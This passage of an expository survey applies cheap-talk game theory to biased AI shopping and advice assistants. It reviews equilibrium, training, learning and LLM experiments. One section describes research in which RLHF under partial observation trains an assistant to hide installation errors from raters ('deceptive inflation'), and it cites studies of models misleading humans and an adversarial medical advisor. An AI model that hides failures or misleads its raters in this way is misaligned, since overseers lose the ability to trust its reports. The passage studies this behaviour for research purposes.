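Their main model has a continuous range of options, starting from the status quo. As the options move away from the status quo, the outcome follows a Brownian motion, a continuous random path. The path drifts down towards the user's ideal of zero at a rate |μ|, and its variance grows by σ² for each unit of distance. The assistant knows the whole path, while the user knows only the starting point, μ and σ. The assistant recommends the first option at which the outcome is b.

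Every earlier option is worse for her, because the path has not yet come down to b. If she goes a distance x further, the expected outcome is b − |μ|x, but the variance is σ²x, so her expected loss is

(b − |μ|x)² + σ²x.

If b ≤ σ²/(2|μ|), no positive x reduces this loss below b², so the user does best to take the advice. She loses b², the same as if she had delegated the decision, but she can still overrule the assistant. The equilibrium also passes Farrell's test for unused messages with a plain meaning.

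With a larger bias, the advice can still hold if the range of options is short enough and the assistant's ideal outcome is better for the user than the status quo. On a short range, the path may never fall to b. The recommended option is then the lowest point on the path, which both parties like best. Since the user can't tell whether this has happened, going further may only make things worse for her.

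Uncertainty about nearby options is not enough. Suppose the user knows how far her best option is from the recommended one, but not in which direction. She follows the recommendation exactly only if both directions are equally likely. Otherwise she moves a little towards the more likely side, which gives the assistant an incentive to slant its advice in response.

A user who asks for code is partly in the position Aybas and Callander describe. Suppose a cloud company's assistant writes her a working program that depends on the company's paid database. She may know why the assistant chose that database, and that a cheaper design exists, without knowing which lines she could safely change. But unlike the receiver in their model, she can change a line, run the program and undo the change, or ask a different assistant. Both options make it much easier to depart from the advice, except where a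 quick test would not reveal the harm, as with a security hole or a bill that grows with use.

A legal draft is closer to the model. A tenant who gets her lease from the landlord's chatbot cannot test it by running it. If she strikes out a clause about repairs, she may find out only in a dispute that another clause depended on it. Standard leases can give her some idea of the alternatives, and a lawyer could give her a better one. If she has neither, she may reasonably sign a draft she knows favours the landlord.

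In both cases, the assistant probably knows less than the model assumes. Aybas and Callander's sender knows the outcome of every option, but a language model can be wrong about whether its own code works. They also show that if the sender knows only part of the range and recommends the last option it knows about, a user facing a bias above σ²/(2|μ|) will go further than the sender advises.

### Why a second round can help

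In the uniform-quadratic model the user has nothing to tell the assistant, so one message might seem to be enough. Krishna and Morgan showed in 2004 that a longer exchange can make both parties better off. Wolitzky works through their construction for b = 0.1, where the best single message tells the user whether her need is below or above 0.3. The longer conversation goes as follows:

1. The assistant says whether her need is below or above 0.2. If it is below, the conversation ends and she buys 0.1.
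2. If it is above, a random draw decides whether they continue. They do so with probability 5/9.
3. If they continue, the assistant says whether her need is below or above 0.4, and she buys 0.3 or 0.7. If they do not, she buys 0.6.

When the need is exactly 0.2, the assistant wants her to buy 0.3. If it says "below", she buys 0.1, and its loss is 0.04. If it says "above", she buys 0.3 if the conversation continues and 0.6 if it doesn't, so its loss is either zero or 0.09. The expected loss from saying "above" is 4/9 × 0.09 = 0.04, so the assistant is indifferent, as it has to be at a boundary. The risk that she will buy 0.6 deters it from exaggerating. If the conversation were certain to continue, the assistant would say "above" here and for somewhat lower needs too, and the scheme would fail.

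The user's average loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300, and the assistant's falls by the same amount. The gain is small, but for biases below 1/8, no neutral mediator passing messages between the two could do better than Krishna and Morgan's scheme. Delegation would cut her loss to 0.01. Longer talk matters more when the bias is between 1/4 and about 0.35, where a single message conveys nothing but another of their constructions still makes both parties better off.

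Neither party can run the draw alone. If the user did, she would always claim that it favoured continuing, because she wants the extra information. Instead, both can name a whole number from 0 to 8 at the same time, add the two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 9. If the remainder is 4 or less, they continue. Otherwise, they treat anything further as babbling, which is always an equilibrium. As long as one of them chooses at random, the other cannot influence the result.

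In an ordinary chat the messages arrive one after another, so whoever names a number second can fix the result. An outside source of chance would be needed, such as a public random number or a real possibility that the user has to leave. Nothing suggests that users and chatbots talk in this way at present, so the theory gives little reason to expect that an ordinary follow-up question will extract more from a biased assistant. (It also leaves out the way a user's beliefs may drift over a long chat.)

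Aumann and Hart (2003) analysed conversations of any length in games with finitely many states and actions. By Wolitzky's summary, it is enough to consider conversations that alternate between a message from the sender and a joint draw of this kind. Aumann and Hart also describe geometrically which payoffs such conversations can reach, but the description is hard to apply outside simple examples.

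### Good equilibria are hard to find

In the uniform-quadratic model, a short formula gives the most informative equilibrium. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows that cheap-talk games in general probably have no comparably easy method, even when the sender sends only one message and there are finitely many states and actions. Finding some equilibrium is trivial, because babbling is one. Finding one that comes close to the best for the sender, or to the best for the two parties together, is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every such game would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Deciding whether any equilibrium gives the sender, or the receiver, more than babbling does is also NP-hard.

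The proof turns a logic puzzle into a cheap-talk game in which the sender's best payoff shows how much of the puzzle can be solved. The problem is hard because the sender can't commit to a rule in advance. If it could, linear programming, a standard method, would quickly find its best rule.

Fast methods exist for solving games in which the number of states is fixed, the receiver has only two actions, or the sender's aims do not depend on the state. The commission examples above are all of the last kind. Games are harder to solve when they have many states and many actions and the sender's aims vary with the state, as they might for an assistant that writes code or contracts.

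The result concerns the hardest games, and a particular chat may be much simpler. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the proof rules out fast methods that always get within 1/113,792 of the sender's best payoff, but fast methods that do slightly worse may still exist. Even so, the result weakens the case for the usual prediction that the two parties will play the best available equilibrium. They may have no practical way to find it, and an economist who knows both payoffs exactly may not either. For complicated questions, the prediction has to rest on how the assistant came to write as it does and how users have learned to interpret its replies.

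## A sender produced by training

The examples so far have assigned the shopping assistant a payoff. In practice, a developer trains a language model, a retailer writes instructions for it, and the model replies to the user. The theory requires a single sender that knows the state, chooses the message and gains or loses from what happens next, and it is not obvious who that sender is.

### The model, the company or the training process

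The retailer has the clearest interest in a sale, but it doesn't know what a particular user needs and doesn't see the reply before she does. It can only set the assistant's instructions in advance, which is closer to commitment than to cheap talk. The model has the information and writes the message, but it earns no commission. Training doesn't involve this user, but it shapes the model's replies by making the kinds that scored well more likely. If the scoring doesn't match the user's interests, the replies will be systematically skewed, as they would be if the model had a bias.

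Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) argue in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* for treating the model itself as an agent, and compare it to a human consultant. The model has information from its training data, its prompt and outside sources, and its possible actions are its replies. Training also leads it to act as though it were maximising implicit preferences, which may differ from the user's. The argument requires only that the model act this way, not that it actually have preferences. They also separate a model's inherent preferences from those a prompt induces, and note that the inherent ones affect how far the model follows the prompt. If a retailer instructs the model to favour expensive laptops, the developer's training therefore limits how well the instruction works.

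In their framework, the assistant's payoff depends on the state and the transcript, but not on the user's subsequent action. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender's payoff depends on the receiver's action but not on the message itself. This difference undermines the argument that babbling is always an equilibrium, because that argument assumes the assistant is indifferent between messages when the user ignores them. An assistant whose payoff rises with accuracy would report the truth even to a user who ignored it, which would give her a reason to start listening.

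A payoff that depends on the transcript can still be bad for the user. Developers commonly optimise chatbots for how helpful a reply seems at the time, and Immorlica and colleagues suggest that this can over-reward replies that are convincing or propose something new. For example, an assistant might dwell on a laptop's one surprising feature. They construct a case in which a rational user gains nothing from an assistant that gives her only accurate information. Developers might avoid the problem by measuring satisfaction after the user has acted. But if a retailer trains its assistant on sales, the payoff again depends on the user's action, and the classical game is the better model.

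A language model may not have a stable payoff function. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) treat both the human and the AI as maximisers of expected utility, but concede that this assumption rarely holds in practice, particularly for neural networks, whose preferences may be non-transitive or depend on context. If an assistant recommends laptop A over B, B over C and C over A, no payoff function describes its choices, because A would need a higher payoff than itself.

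Dependence on context is a smaller problem for the theory, which can assign a different bias to each context. But the user then has to know which context she is in. In *Just Ask for a Table*, a short request for a neutral table removed most of the sponsored recommendations, which suggests that even small changes in context matter.

Herrmann and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that if delegation is hard to justify even with a rational, transparent agent, it must be harder with an opaque one. That defence is weaker for cheap talk, where the pessimistic results come from a sender that exploits every chance to exaggerate. A less consistent sender might miss some of those chances. It seems safest to treat the trained model as the sender and its bias as a testable hypothesis about how it behaves.

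### A bias that nobody chose

In RLHF, human raters compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the language model to score well on those predictions. The standard theory assumes that raters see everything that happened. If G(s) is the true value of a sequence of events s, a rater prefers s to s′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β[G(s) − G(s′)])),

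where β measures how reliably the rater picks the better one. With enough comparisons, these probabilities determine G up to a constant, so training aims at the right target.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the case where the rater sees only part of s. The rater forms a belief about what happened and compares expected values under that belief. Standard training doesn't account for this, so it learns G<sub>obs</sub>(s), the value the rater expects after seeing the visible part of s, instead of G(s). It then favours the *policy*, or rule of behaviour, with the highest average G<sub>obs</sub>.

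In one of their examples, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a package called CUDA. The rater sees only a log. Installing the driver is worth 1 point, and successfully installing CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant hides the error message. The log shows a successful installation whether or not the assistant hides errors, but after a hidden failure it looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after the driver.

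Suppose the installation works half of the time, and a rater who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks a hidden failure is as likely as no attempt. The total would be 1 with no attempt and −5 with a hidden failure, so the rater values this log at −2. The rater therefore estimates that an assistant that hides errors averages (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, when its true average is (11 − 5)/2 = 3. An assistant that logs its errors averages 3.5, and the rater estimates this correctly.

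In the table's second case, the installation works only 10 per cent of the time and the rater is 90 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure.

| After installing the driver | True value, 50% success | As the rater sees it | True value, 10% success | As the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

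In the first case, training selects the assistant that hides errors. Hiding errors beats logging them whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/6. In the second case, stopping is best, but a suspicious rater marks stopping down so heavily that training selects an assistant that makes a hopeless attempt and logs it honestly. Lang and colleagues trained a system on a synthetic rater's choices in both cases, and it behaved as predicted in the table.

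The two failures have names. For each sequence of events, the *overestimation error* is the amount by which the rater's estimate exceeds the true value, or zero if it does not. The *underestimation error* is the shortfall in the other direction. Compared with a truly optimal policy, a policy shows:

- *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks better to the rater;
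- *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower and its true value is also lower.

The assistant that hides errors shows deceptive inflation, because its average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with zero for the honest assistant. The hopeless attempt shows overjustification, because it removes an underestimation error of 5.4 but lowers true value from 1 to −2.5. Another example of overjustification in the paper is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

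The theorem covers settings in which each state always produces the same observation. In these settings, a policy that is optimal according to RLHF but not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is truly optimal but not optimal according to RLHF.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, how good it looks minus how good it is equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The policy that RLHF selects looks better than the truly optimal policy but is worse, so this difference is larger for the RLHF policy. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower underestimation error, which is overjustification.

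Nobody in this account has to want the user deceived. The developer asks for good installations and the rater gives an honest opinion. The bias comes from the rater's fixed beliefs, which do not adjust to the policy that training produces. If the rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, good and bad surprises would average out and training would aim at the true value again. A receiver in equilibrium has exactly this knowledge, so the result depends on raters being less well informed than classical receivers. (Raters may also reward agreement for its own sake, which is a separate source of bias.)

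This is an early result with deliberately tiny examples. It assumes that raters compute expected values over whole sequences of events, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. In the model, what the rater sees depends only on the state of the computer, so it leaves out the case closest to cheap talk, where the assistant tells the rater what happened.

Later versions of the paper cite two 2024 studies of language models, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* by Denison and colleagues and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen and colleagues, as showing similar deception when raters see only part of what happened or have little time. They also mention a proposal by Mallen and Belrose to mix a few expensive ratings based on full information with many cheap ones.

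Another possible remedy is to account for the rater's limited view. When the training procedure was given the synthetic rater's beliefs, it found the best policy in three of four tests, but in the other the assistant still hid errors. The log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices gave no evidence of which the rater preferred. With real raters, the developer would also have to find out what they believe.

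### Learning instead of reasoning

Even if training gives the sender a clear payoff, it may not lead to the equilibrium that game theory predicts. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) study this in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, using the uniform-quadratic game with a sender that learns by trial and error. The state takes one of K evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and there are K messages. The sender keeps a table of estimates Q(θ, m) of what each message m earns in each state θ. After receiving a payoff u, it updates the estimate for the message it has just sent:

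new Q(θ, m) = (1 − α) × old Q(θ, m) + α × u,

where α is the learning rate. It tends to send the messages with the highest estimates but occasionally picks one at random. The receiver knows the sender's current rule and always takes the best action given that rule, though she can't tell which messages are random.

If learning settles down with little randomness left, it settles close to an equilibrium. When the assistant's and the user's interests are aligned, that equilibrium cannot be babbling. Suppose every message is equally likely in every state, so the user always buys 0.5. By chance, the assistant starts to send one message slightly more often when the need is 0.9. The user then buys slightly more than 0.5 after receiving that message, so sending it earns the assistant more reward in high states and less in low ones. The assistant learns to send it more often in high states and less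 often in low ones, which makes the message more informative still. Babbling is still an equilibrium by definition, but this learner moves away from it.

With aligned interests, Calvano and colleagues show that learning can settle near an equilibrium only if it meets three conditions:

- the states that share a message form an unbroken run;
- the middle state shares its message with no other;
- neighbouring groups of states differ in size by at most one.

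These conditions limit how much information can be lost. For K = 21, the worst case has groups of one, two, three and four states on either side of the middle state. Even this case delivers 98 per cent of the gain that full honesty would bring over babbling. As the grid gets finer, the guaranteed share approaches 100 per cent. The bound is tight because learning ends near the worst case with positive probability.

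In the simulations with K = 21, the sender reached between 98.0 and 99.5 per cent of the possible gain when it started from babbling, and between 98.5 and 99.7 per cent when it started from full honesty. None of these runs ended at full honesty, because the sender chose some messages at random early in training. If the message for 0.1 is sometimes sent at random, a user who reads it buys something closer to 0.5. The sender then does better by sending the message for a more extreme state, and states near the ends of the range begin to share messages. When the randomness was reduced very slowly, the runs nearly always ended at full honesty.

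With a bias above 1/(2(K − 1)), which is 0.025 for K = 21, the probability of settling near any Crawford-Sobel equilibrium is zero, so the sender's language never stops changing. Calvano and colleagues simulated biases of 0.1 and 0.2. The sender used the same message for all states above some cut-off. Below it, the messages revealed the state almost exactly, but their meanings kept shifting because the sender in each state drifted towards the message used for the states just above. Eventually the sender sent the message once used for the lowest state only at random, so the user responded to it with about 0.5. The sender then began using that message for states near the middle, and the cycle continued.

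Both parties did better on average than in the best equilibrium. In the continuous game, the best equilibrium at these biases has only two intervals, with the boundary at 0.3 or 0.1, so much of the information is lost. The learning sender can convey more because it is slow to exploit the user's trust. A fully strategic sender would exaggerate as soon as the user believed it, but a learning sender has to learn by trial and error that exaggerating raises its payoff, and by then the user has adjusted. Calvano and colleagues conclude that a platform may do better by leaving its advice to a learning algorithm than by calculating the best equilibrium itself. The higher payoffs were found in simulations, and the theorem shows only that learning does not settle at an equilibrium.

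Condorelli and Furlan (2023) simulated the same game in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, but with a receiver that also learns by reinforcement. Their results are closer to the classical theory. Play converged to equilibrium, and the messages became less informative as the bias grew. At intermediate biases, they were about as informative as in the best or second-best equilibrium.

The difference in receivers probably explains much of the disagreement. Calvano and colleagues assume a user who always knows the sender's current rule, and show that their result also holds if she only learns faster than the sender. They conjecture that if she learned more slowly, the messages would carry less information and might become babbling. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver, which does not learn faster than the sender, does get less information, but more than babbling would give.

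Chatbot users are unlikely to know a new model's rule when the model is released, so they may not get the higher payoffs. Both papers also describe a sender that learns from how the receiver acts, which resembles an assistant trained on sales more than one trained on ratings. A language model also doesn't have to invent a code. When Calvano and colleagues added a small penalty for departing from a natural vocabulary, or some users who took messages literally, the same patterns appeared and the sender came to use the natural vocabulary.

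### When the user does not know the bias

If training can create a bias that nobody chose, the user is unlikely to know b. Morgan and Stocken (2003) studied a similar problem in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, where investors do not know whether an analyst's incentives match their own. They found that any uncertainty about the analyst's incentives rules out full revelation, just as a known bias does.

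The two laptop contracts from earlier show what happens instead. The user's prior that the laptop suits her is still 40 per cent, but now she thinks there is a probability q that the assistant works under the satisfaction contract, and otherwise it earns a commission on every sale. Under the satisfaction contract it tells the truth, and under the commission contract it always writes "it suits you". After reading that sentence, the probability that the laptop suits her is

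0.4 / (1 − 0.6q).

The user buys when q is at least 1/3, because her posterior is then at least one half. If q is one half, her posterior is about 57 per cent, the same as under the half-honest rule that an assistant known to earn commission could not sustain. An assistant on commission now benefits because the user thinks it might be honest. Her average payoff is 0.1, compared with 0.4 if she were sure the assistant had the satisfaction contract. When q is below 1/3, nobody buys, and even an honest assistant loses its sales because users suspect it earns commission.

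"It does not suit you" is completely believable, because only an honest assistant would write it. Morgan and Stocken similarly find that under certain conditions analysts with aligned incentives can credibly convey bad news, but never good news. They also find that broad categories, like the rankings brokerages use, arise in equilibrium.

A working paper called *Credibility and cheap talk of securities analysts* makes a related prediction, that investors react more to bad news than to good, and that the gap widens as they grow more suspicious. In the laptop example with q at 0.8, good news raises the user's belief by 37 percentage points and bad news lowers it by 40. With q at 0.5, good news raises it by only 17 points, while bad news still lowers it by 40. The paper found support for its prediction in a large database of earnings forecasts.

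If the only possible bias comes from a commission, the user can believe the assistant when it says "it does not suit you", because a commission can only make it too keen to sell. Training could bias it in either direction, and if the assistant might have learned to be too cautious, the user has reason to doubt bad news as well.

Uncertainty about b also makes delegation riskier. If b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.24, its average is 0.12, but a user who lets the assistant choose her laptop loses 0.029 on average, twice as much as when b is certain to be 0.12. Herrmann and colleagues show that willingness to delegate every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. The user would have to agree with the AI's ranking of every pair of options after learning exactly what it believes and values. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less alignment, because the AI's better information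 can outweigh its different aims.

Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a more extreme uncertainty in *Friend or Foe*. An AI advises on a risky medical treatment and is either fully aligned with the system's designer or wants the opposite. The designer knows from past data what share of patients need the treatment, and the AI's reports must be consistent with that share. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who does not, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated.

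Suppose 40 per cent of patients need the treatment, and the designer lets the AI see an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. Suppose also that the smaller group is exactly the patients who need treatment. In the best case, the AI reports this and the designer earns 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do. This report matches the data, because two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent. The designer then treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient. Without the AI, the designer would treat nobody and earn 0.

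The designer can limit the damage by choosing what the AI sees. If only 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the attribute separates 1 per cent of patients from the rest, a hostile AI can cause at most that 1 per cent to receive treatment wrongly. It can't claim that most of the other 99 per cent need treatment, because the data rule that out. An aligned AI can also do little good, earning at most 0.01 per patient. When half of all patients need treatment, the safeguard is weaker, because a claim that just over half of the 99 per cent need treatment would fit the data.

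Fudenberg and Liang therefore advise revealing attributes that identify rare groups with a high need for treatment and leaving other patients pooled. Their worst case is harsher than what a shopper is likely to face, since a retailer's assistant gains from selling her a laptop but gains nothing extra if it is the wrong one.

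## What language models say when given a bias

An experimenter can create a biased sender by telling a language model that it has a bias, which is faster than training one by trial and error. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the uniform-quadratic game and told them the state, the bias and the payoffs. The models almost always wrote a precise number, close to the true state plus the bias.

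### Eight models and 39,569 messages

In each trial, the prompt gives the model a state θ, written to six decimal places, and a bias of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. The model must reply with one short message and no explanation. The prompt comes in three versions:

- *neutral*, which gives both parties' payoff formulas;
- *payoff-maximising*, which makes the model's own payoff its objective and adds that it wants the receiver to choose θ + b;
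- *honesty*, which calls the model an advisor and stresses accurate and honest communication before giving its payoff formula.

The first version of the paper tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model received the same 200 states at every bias and in every version of the prompt, which makes 12,000 messages. The revised version adds four *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Extra runs, most of them with a hint described below, bring the total to 39,569 messages.

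These messages go to a *decoder* instead of a user. The decoder is a statistical procedure that learns from examples how a model's messages relate to the true state. For example, if a model always adds 0.12 to the state, the decoder learns to subtract 0.12. For each combination of model, bias and prompt, it learns from four fifths of the 200 cases and estimates the state in the remaining fifth, repeating this until it has an estimate for every case. Each estimate counts as the receiver's action.

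To measure how much the messages reveal, Hasani Balyani and colleagues sort the states into 20 equal bins, do the same with the actions, and calculate the *mutual information*

I = Σ p(r, c) log [ p(r, c) / (p(r) p(c)) ],

where p(r, c) is the share of cases with the state in bin r and the action in bin c, and p(r) and p(c) are the shares for each bin alone. Dividing by the largest possible value, log 20, puts full revelation at 1 and babbling at 0. At b = 0.12, a user who learns only whether her need is above or below 0.26 gets 0.18 on this scale.

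### The truth plus the bias

Across the positive biases, the information in the models' messages stayed between 0.82 and 0.96. The most informative equilibrium allows between 0.18 and 0.53. The first version of the paper gives the details for the original four models, including the straight line that best predicts the number a model writes from the true state:

| Bias b | Number written | Information | Most that equilibrium allows |
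|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 + 0.999θ | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 0.035 + 0.994θ | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 0.077 + 0.968θ | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 0.130 + 0.904θ | 0.78 | 0.18 |

The models wrote the state itself when they had no bias and added roughly the bias to it when they had one, which Hasani Balyani and colleagues call linear exaggeration. At the largest bias, 0.12, the slope of the message against the state falls to 0.90. This is partly because the scale ends at 1, so a model cannot add the full 0.12 for a user who needs more than 0.88, but that limit alone would lower the slope only to about 0.96.

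The messages became less informative as the bias grew, but much more slowly than the theory predicts. Raising the bias by 0.1 lowered the information by about 0.12, compared with 0.30 in equilibrium. At b = 0.12, the decoder's average loss was 0.010, while a user in the two-interval equilibrium loses 0.035.

The wording of the prompt made almost no difference to how much the models revealed. Models told to maximise their own payoff and models told to be honest differed by at most 0.04, and which group revealed more depended on how the decoder worked.

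One possible explanation is that the models did not understand the game, so Hasani Balyani and colleagues asked each of the original four for the receiver's and the sender's ideal actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly in 15 of 15 tests, GPT-4o in 13, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 10 and Llama in one. Llama may have just repeated the number in its prompt, but excluding Llama barely changed the results.

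### A hint about intervals

Another possibility is that the models understood the payoffs but could not work out the equilibrium. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told all eight models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries lie. At b = 0.04 there are four intervals, with boundaries at 0.010, 0.180 and 0.510, so a model that cut the range into equal quarters would get the boundaries wrong.

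The table shows how often each model then named a correct equilibrium interval. The last column shows how often the model still named an interval from the true equilibrium in a control where the hint gave two intervals too many, a number that cannot occur in equilibrium at that bias.

| Model | b = 0.01 | b = 0.04 | b = 0.08 | b = 0.12 | After the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98% | 99% | 96% | 84% | 9–35% |
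| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 80% | 65% | 75% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27% | 28% | 41% | 64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 41% | 45% | 20% | 21% | 0–1% |
| The four earlier models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The earlier models never named a correct interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made up more intervals than the hint mentioned, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ignored the hint. The reasoning models could often calculate the boundaries, so a lack of math ability does not explain why they wrote exact numbers without the hint.

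The responses to the wrong hint show how much the models relied on being given the number of intervals. A model that worked out the equilibrium itself would have noticed that four intervals do not fit at b = 0.12 and used two. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash did anything like this, and only in a minority of cases. The reasoning models did reason two to three times as long when given the false number. Some of these runs are incomplete. For example, GPT-5.5 has only 89 of its 200 messages at b = 0.12.

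### Two faults in the measurement

The result depends on a decoder that can read numbers. The paper's decoding algorithm uses *sentence embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Embeddings work well for topics but do not preserve the value of a figure such as 0.0592. With embeddings alone, the original four models' messages scored 0.30 on average, against an equilibrium average of 0.32. This could have led someone to conclude that the models were playing the equilibrium almost perfectly.

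A check at zero bias exposed the fault in the embedding decoder. With no bias, the models wrote the state itself, so a working decoder should recover it almost exactly, but this one explained only 53 per cent of the variation. The reported results use a decoder that explained 99 per cent. It reads the number where there is one, as in 98 per cent of messages, and uses embeddings otherwise.

The other fault was in the method for counting intervals, which was meant to be the main test of whether models reveal too much. The method chose the number of steps that best fitted the receiver's actions, with a penalty of log 200, or about 5.3, for each extra step. This penalty was too large, because the squared deviations of 200 actions between 0 and 1 from their mean add up to only about 17. As a result, the method counted two intervals even for a perfect seven-interval sender.

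The first version of the paper reported about two intervals at every bias because of an error, which Hasani Balyani and colleagues later fixed by rescaling the penalty to the noise in the data. They now require any such method to pass tests on artificial senders, including one that plays the equilibrium perfectly and one that babbles. The finding of linear exaggeration still holds because it depends on the information measure and the fitted lines.

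### Why equilibrium play would have cost the models

The sender's average loss still equals the receiver's plus b², because the decoder learns from each model's own messages and so its estimates are correct on average. The model cannot change b², so it does best by making the decoder as accurate as possible. Writing θ, θ + b or any other exact code works equally well.

When the bias is b = 0.01, the sender loses 0.0001 with an exact code and 0.0034, or 34 times as much, in equilibrium. After the hint, the reasoning models that switched to intervals at the smallest bias moved from the lower loss to the higher one. Being vague therefore did not help a model that was told to maximise its payoff.

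In Crawford and Sobel's game, the assistant has an incentive to exaggerate because the user's interpretation of messages does not change when the assistant changes what it writes. Here the decoder adjusts to whatever rule the model follows. The model is therefore like a sender who commits to a rule the receiver knows, and with these payoffs such a sender does best by revealing everything. The partition equilibrium is a prediction for a different game from the one that produced the scores.

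However, the three prompts mention only a receiver who will read the message and act, and none of them states that she knows b, as the decoder does. A model writing for a credulous receiver would also write θ + b. The decoder can subtract b to recover θ, but the same message would mislead a credulous receiver every time.

The study doesn't distinguish between these cases, because nobody acted on the messages. It shows how much a reader could recover after seeing 160 earlier messages from the same model alongside the true states. A real shopper sees one recommendation and may never learn her true need. Hasani Balyani and colleagues call the decoder an idealised receiver and do not claim that language models are honest in general or in deployment.

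The range of situations is also narrow. The biases are all upward and stop at 0.12, well below the 0.25 at which theory predicts that no information gets through. The model receives the state as an exact figure, which encourages it to reply with one, whereas a shopping assistant has to use reviews and a description to judge how powerful a laptop someone needs.

If the reader believed every number, a biased model would benefit from exaggerating but not from being vague. For vagueness to help the model, an experimenter would need a reader who disbelieves exact figures but acts on broad categories, as users do in the two-interval equilibrium.

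### People in the same role

Human senders also reveal more than equilibrium allows. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, ran one of the main experiments. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely, and the receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9. If the state was s and the action a, the receiver earned

110 − 10 |s − a|<sup>1.4</sup>

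points. The sender's formula had s + d in place of s, so d was the bias. The sender could name any set of states, and the receiver saw one number drawn at random from that set. Cai and Wang chose four biases that lead to four different predictions:

| Bias d | States the sender groups together in the most informative equilibrium | Predicted correlation of state and action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 1.00 |
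| 1.2 | 1 and 3; 5, 7 and 9 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 0.71 |
| 4 | All five | 0 |

As the bias grew, messages carried less information and receivers relied on them less, as predicted. But at d = 4, where babbling is the only equilibrium, states, messages and actions were all still positively correlated. When receivers saw the message "5", 44 per cent of the states were 1, 16 per cent were 3, 29 per cent were 5, 6 per cent were 7 and 5 per cent were 9. A receiver who knew these frequencies would have done best to choose 3, earning about 80 points on average, compared with about 70 for the equilibrium action of 5.

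The largest group of these messages fits the formula the language models followed, because a sender who sees 1 and adds a bias of 4 writes "5". The next largest group fits honest reporting. But people differed from one another far more than the models did. Some told the truth, some added their bias, and many sent "9", the most common message, whatever the state.

Even so, average earnings were close to the equilibrium prediction. Cai and Wang attribute this to random pairing, because a trusting receiver might meet an honest sender or an exaggerating one, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled. The extra information in the messages did not make the players better off overall because receivers did not interpret it correctly.

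Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) review this literature in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations* and find over-communication in many experiments. Hsieh and Wang (2016) report it for Taiwanese subjects in *Cheap Talk Games*, so it is not limited to one country.

The survey describes an experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz that is closer to the laptop shop. Sellers knew whether an asset was of low, medium or high quality, and buyers made bids. Theory predicted that suspicion would stop all trade, whether or not sellers could talk. When sellers could talk, more assets were sold, mainly because gullible buyers believed inflated claims and often overpaid. Over-communication by the sender does little to help a buyer who believes such claims.

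People also seem to find it harder to misstate the facts than a payoff table implies. Wang, Spezio and Camerer tracked senders' eyes and found that they looked too much at the payoffs for the true state, and that their pupils widened more when the message was further from the truth. Blume and colleagues note that this could reflect guilt or just mental effort.

It is less clear whether people learn to exploit each other. Cai and Wang found no trend over 31 rounds. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) ran an experiment with two competing senders whose biases the receiver did not know. The senders exaggerated more over time, and communication broke down. A language model that starts every conversation afresh cannot learn from one conversation to the next, but its developer may train it on the results of many conversations.

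People use vague language when they can. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters studied a leader who learned whether a joint project was of low, intermediate or high value. In the intermediate case, the leader did better if the other player did not know the exact value. Leaders who could send only precise messages often lied that the value was high, while those who could also send vague messages did that instead. Their partners should have inferred from the vagueness that the value was intermediate, but they did not.

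The language models were free to write any short message, so they could also have been vague, but they rarely were. The comparison is loose because no partner's response rewarded them for being vague.

### False statements about one's own move

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, the model could not gain anything by giving a false number once the decoder had learned the model's habits. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested 18 models in games where a false statement could benefit the model if the other player believed it. They never asked any of the models to deceive.

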